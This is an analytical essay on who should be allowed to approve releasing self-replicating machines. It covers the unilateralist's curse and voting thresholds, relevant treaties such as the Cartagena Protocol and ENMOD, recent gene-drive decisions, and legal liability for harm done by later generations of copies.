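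Under the second method, a party's confidence can change a great deal. Suppose that before anyone looks at the evidence, a release seems as likely to be good as bad, and that each party judges correctly 95 per cent of the time. A party that judges the release good should be 95 per cent confident. If it learns that another, equally well-informed party has judged the release bad, its confidence should fall to 50 per cent. If two such parties have judged it bad, its confidence should fall to 5 per cent. But another party may have held back only because it lacked money or feared prosecution, in which case its inaction reveals little about its judgment.

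Voting also helps, but the number of votes required matters. The table assumes ten parties, each with a 5 per cent chance of judging wrongly in either direction.

| Approvals needed | Chance that a bad release goes ahead | Chance that the group blocks a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 40% | almost zero |
| 3 of 10 | 1.2% | almost zero |
| 6 of 10 | 0.0003% | 0.006% |
| 10 of 10 | almost zero | 40% |

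Requiring unanimity therefore blocks justified releases as often as letting any one party act allows unjustified ones. If an asteroid were approaching, giving each of the ten parties a veto would create a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them wrongly blocked the rescue. In this example, a simple majority would make very few mistakes, and even requiring three approvals would prevent most of them.

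Real parties do worse than this because their errors aren't independent. If all ten rely on the same faulty model of how the machines spread, they will all make the same mistake, and a vote won't catch it. Voting works better when the parties have run separate tests. A monopoly like IntelRep would reduce the ten parties to one, which lowers the chance of a mistaken release from 40 to 5 per cent if it judges no better than the others. Requiring several independent groups to approve its decisions would lower the chance further.

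The main objection to the conformity principle is that people who acted alone have often done a lot of good. For example, a scientist who had deferred to her colleagues might never have published the discovery that proved them wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle.

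This objection to deference is good in general but weaker for replicators, because people may be unable to remove a mistaken release the way they can ignore or correct a mistaken book. History is also a biased guide to actions that could kill everyone, since nobody would have survived to record one that did. The principle needs to restrain only the release itself, so dissenters can still publish their reasons, build defences in closed facilities and try to persuade the others.

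One party might be right about a release when the others are wrong and no time is left to persuade them. Its confidence can't show that it is in this position, since mistaken parties are confident too. It would need evidence that the others had not seen or had refused to look at, and it should have offered them that evidence before acting. The case for acting alone would be stronger if they had failed to answer than if they had studied the evidence and said no.

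### What treaties cover

No treaty gives anyone the authority to approve a replicator on behalf of the whole world. Four treaties come closest to covering a release on Earth.

| Treaty | Main rule | Could it cover a metal replicator? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Members may not develop or keep biological agents without a peaceful purpose | Probably not |
| ENMOD (1976) | Members may not use environmental modification as a weapon against each other | Possibly, if the release is hostile |
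| Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) | Members must control the risks of modified organisms and avoid damaging other countries' environments | Only under its general duties |
| Cartagena Protocol (2000) | An importing country must agree before the first shipment of a modified organism for release | No |

The two arms treaties restrict activities according to their purpose, so they offer little protection against well-meant mistakes. The Biological Weapons Convention allows agents for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", which could include a defensive microbe. ENMOD, the treaty against using environmental changes as weapons, bans hostile techniques that have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. It defines these techniques as deliberate manipulation of natural processes, and it is debatable whether that covers machines that consume a forest. It also expressly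 exempts peaceful uses, and fewer than half the world's countries have joined.

The Cartagena Protocol comes closest to requiring consent. Its "advance informed agreement" procedure applies to imports of living modified organisms that people intend to introduce into the environment (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2012). The procedure works well for a box of modified seeds, but a gene-drive mosquito that flies across a border has no importer. The country it came from has to warn its neighbours only if it learns that significant harm is likely. The United States has joined neither the Protocol nor the Convention on Biological Diversity.

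No treaty appears to have a rule specifically for non-biological replicators. Freitas and Merkle noted in 2004 that authorities had issued safety guidelines for replicators made by biotechnology, while guidelines for nanotechnology had only been proposed. They thought the US Food and Drug Administration was unlikely ever to approve for general use a non-biological medical device that could replicate inside a patient. National laws on medicines, pollution and property could still stop some releases.

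Under general international law, countries also have a duty not to let activities on their territory cause significant damage to other countries. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that they must assess industrial projects that risk such damage. This requirement would presumably cover a release of self-replicating machines. But a government that made the assessment and consulted its neighbours would not need their permission to go ahead.

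### Recent decisions on living replicators

Governments have argued about releasing engineered organisms for more than a decade without agreeing on a ban. According to the campaign group Third World Network, many diplomats at the 2014 biodiversity talks had instructions to seek a complete moratorium on releasing organisms made by synthetic biology, the design or redesign of living things. Brazil, Canada, New Zealand, Australia and the UK led the opposition. The resulting decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *New and emerging issues*, cited an earlier call for a precautionary approach.

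In 2016 the parties rejected a moratorium on gene drives, but asked for caution in field trials and careful risk assessment (Lenta.ru, *Разрешено применение генетически модифицированных комаров в качестве оружия*, 2016). In 2018 they added that governments should consider a release only after a case-by-case assessment and with measures in place to manage the risks. These decisions carry political weight but don't bind countries as the treaty does.

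At a meeting in Abu Dhabi in October 2025, members of the IUCN, a union of governments and conservation groups, narrowly rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species. They adopted a policy that favours precaution and case-by-case decisions. The vote has no legal force, but it matters because many of the members are conservationists. Some fear what engineered organisms would do to wild species, while others hope to use them to save endangered species.

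The biodiversity talks have also been slow. At the 2024 conference, countries disagreed about whether to keep reviewing new developments in synthetic biology regularly, and about a plan to help poorer countries build their own expertise, according to Third World Network. The resulting decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2024), included terms of reference for an expert group. Chauhan (2026), in *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi*, reports only mixed consensus at a preparatory meeting for the next conference.

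That conference ended in Yerevan, Armenia, on 31 October 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity's closing press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), lists decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of living modified organisms, but does not describe them. It also reports that countries agreed on how a new permanent body on indigenous peoples and local communities will work. This is relevant to consent because it should give those groups a stronger voice in biodiversity policy, though none of these decisions would give them a say over a metal replicator.

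### Who answers for the later copies?

Someone who releases a simple self-replicating machine is responsible for the harm its descendants do, even if that harm comes in the 40th generation, after his death. A man isn't blamed for his great-grandchildren's crimes because they make their own choices, but a simple machine only follows its design. In the same way, someone who lights a fire in dry grass is responsible for the last house that burns as well as the first, because he could foresee that the fire would spread.

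In a related English case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held a mill owner liable for flooding a neighbour's mine from his reservoir, although he had not been careless himself. A later case limited this liability to kinds of damage that people could have foreseen. It would usually still cover damage done by mutant replicators, because everyone who releases machines that copy themselves knows that some copies may be faulty, even though nobody can predict which mutation will occur.

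Hijacking is different because another person chooses to do harm. Most of the blame belongs to the hijacker, though whoever left millions of easily altered machines in the open should bear some of it.

Making the releaser pay for damage does not deter reckless releases if the harm could far exceed the releaser's wealth. Suppose a company worth $1 billion plans a release with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $1 million. Any profit above that makes the release look worthwhile to its shareholders. A government could require insurance or a large deposit beforehand, but no insurer could cover $1 trillion. If the government still wanted the release, it would have to accept the rest of the liability, and its taxpayers would have a reason to ask how good the safeguards were.

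It may also be hard to identify whose machines caused the harm. Designers could put an identifying mark in each blueprint for the machines to copy, although a mutation or a thief could remove it. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California faced a similar problem with a drug that many companies had sold, and let victims recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. This would work badly for replicators, because a company that released 1 per cent of the original machines might be responsible for nearly all of the later ones if its machines copied themselves faster.

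A supplement to the Cartagena Protocol, in force since 2018, covers damage from living modified organisms that have crossed a border. It requires countries to make the responsible operator, who may be the developer or the permit holder, take measures to prevent or repair the damage. Countries may set time and financial limits on this duty. A time limit is reasonable for most accidents, but it would excuse the people responsible for a release whose worst effects appeared a century later.

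Approval by other governments should spread the responsibility for a release without removing it from the people who carry it out. If those people hid an unfavourable test, the approval is worth very little, and they deserve more blame than if they had never asked. If they were honest, every government that voted in favour shares the duty to compensate the victims and help stop the machines. That duty includes paying people to keep looking for them, because an untracked descendant can do great harm before anyone knows whom to ask for help.
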